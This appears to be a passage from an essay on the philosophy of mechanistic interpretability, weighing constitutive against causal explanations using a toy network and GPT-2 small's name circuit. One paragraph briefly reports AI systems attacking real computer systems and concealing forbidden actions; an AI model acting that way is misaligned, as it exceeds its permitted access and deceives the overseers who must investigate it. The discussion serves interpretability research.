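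We can apply the procedure to the small network, with inputs of 0s and 1s, by asking why it answers "different relation" rather than "same relation" on (1, 0, 0, 0). The unit h1 is active in this run, but it is also active on (1, 0, 1, 0), where the answer is "same relation", so its activity does not distinguish this run from all the alternatives. In every alternative, the differences within the two pairs are equal, and in this run they are not. This explains the answer, and the explanation need not mention h1, even though h1 is a constituent. If we instead ask why the answer differs from the one for (0, 0, 0, 0), the activity of h1 becomes relevant.

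Krickel and colleagues hold that constitutive relevance is necessary but not sufficient for a detail to belong in an explanation. An abstract explanation can be complete, such as the explanation that a signal passes between two groups of neurons because they are synchronised. This gives interpretability researchers a reasonable way to leave most of a circuit out of an explanation. But the procedure starts from the full mechanism, so researchers can use it to decide which known constituents to omit, not when to stop looking for unknown ones. Krickel and colleagues present it as an ideal and accept that real research is messier.

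### New prompts and retrained models

The result of an intervention holds for the prompts researchers tested. Whether it holds for other prompts depends on what else changes with them. Suppose all the positive texts in an experiment are about films and all the negative ones are about politics. No test on these texts can distinguish a component for sentiment from one for topic, and a steering vector that seems to control sentiment may fail on a positive text about politics. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends that researchers state which variations they tested, so that others can predict where the result might fail.

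Knowing what the constituents do and how they work together helps with this prediction. The account of the name circuit suggested that repeating "Mary" would confuse GPT-2 small, and it did. A researcher who knew only that knocking out certain heads lowers the score would have had no reason to try repeating the name, even if they called those heads constituents.

Even the weakest claim needs a new test after retraining. Suppose retraining raised the small network's 0.99 weights to 1, so that the network always answered "same relation". A probe on h1 and h2 would still detect a mismatch in the first pair, but neither unit would be causally relevant to the answer any longer, because overwriting either one with a value it can take would not change the answer. An earlier circuit can still be a good hypothesis about the new model, particularly if most weights have barely changed.

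### Whether causal claims are enough

For most of these purposes, the researcher can ignore the philosophical question of what constitution is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and now tries to solve practical problems directly, judging its progress by empirical feedback. A pragmatist could go further and argue that causal claims suffice for every practical purpose. Şerban's argument that interlevel experiments establish only causal mediation would support this, because it leaves no additional fact about constitution to use.

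The pragmatist has a strong case when people want to know why something happened. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know which factors in the context drove the model's decision, which calls for an etiological explanation. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, show that such an explanation need not describe the underlying mechanism. If someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law relating a gas's temperature to its volume helps explain why it popped without mentioning molecules.

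But the same law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that they do. Siegel and Craver hold that a constitutive explanation of a regularity requires some, but not all, of the information about the mechanism. Likewise, the rule "choose the name that occurs once" helps explain why GPT-2 small produced "Mary" on one occasion, but not why the model follows the rule. A pragmatist may reply that practical work rarely needs to explain why a model follows a rule, and that when it does, claims about mediation will provide the explanation.

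*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* replies that practical success supports only limited conclusions. Pragmatists test their methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for their real goals. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. For example, probes that use features from sparse autoencoders have failed when the type of text changed.

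This reply is most convincing for claims of completeness and absence. Suppose a developer wants to assure a regulator that a model has lost a dangerous capacity. Experiments showing that certain components affect the capacity, however many there are, leave open whether other components could replace them, so the developer needs evidence about the remaining components.

A pragmatist can accept this without accepting that constitution differs from causation, because "no influence bypasses these components" is also a causal claim. But this claim covers every route through the network, so the developer has to say what counts as a component and which behaviour the list of components is for. The pragmatist had hoped to avoid these questions about parts and wholes.
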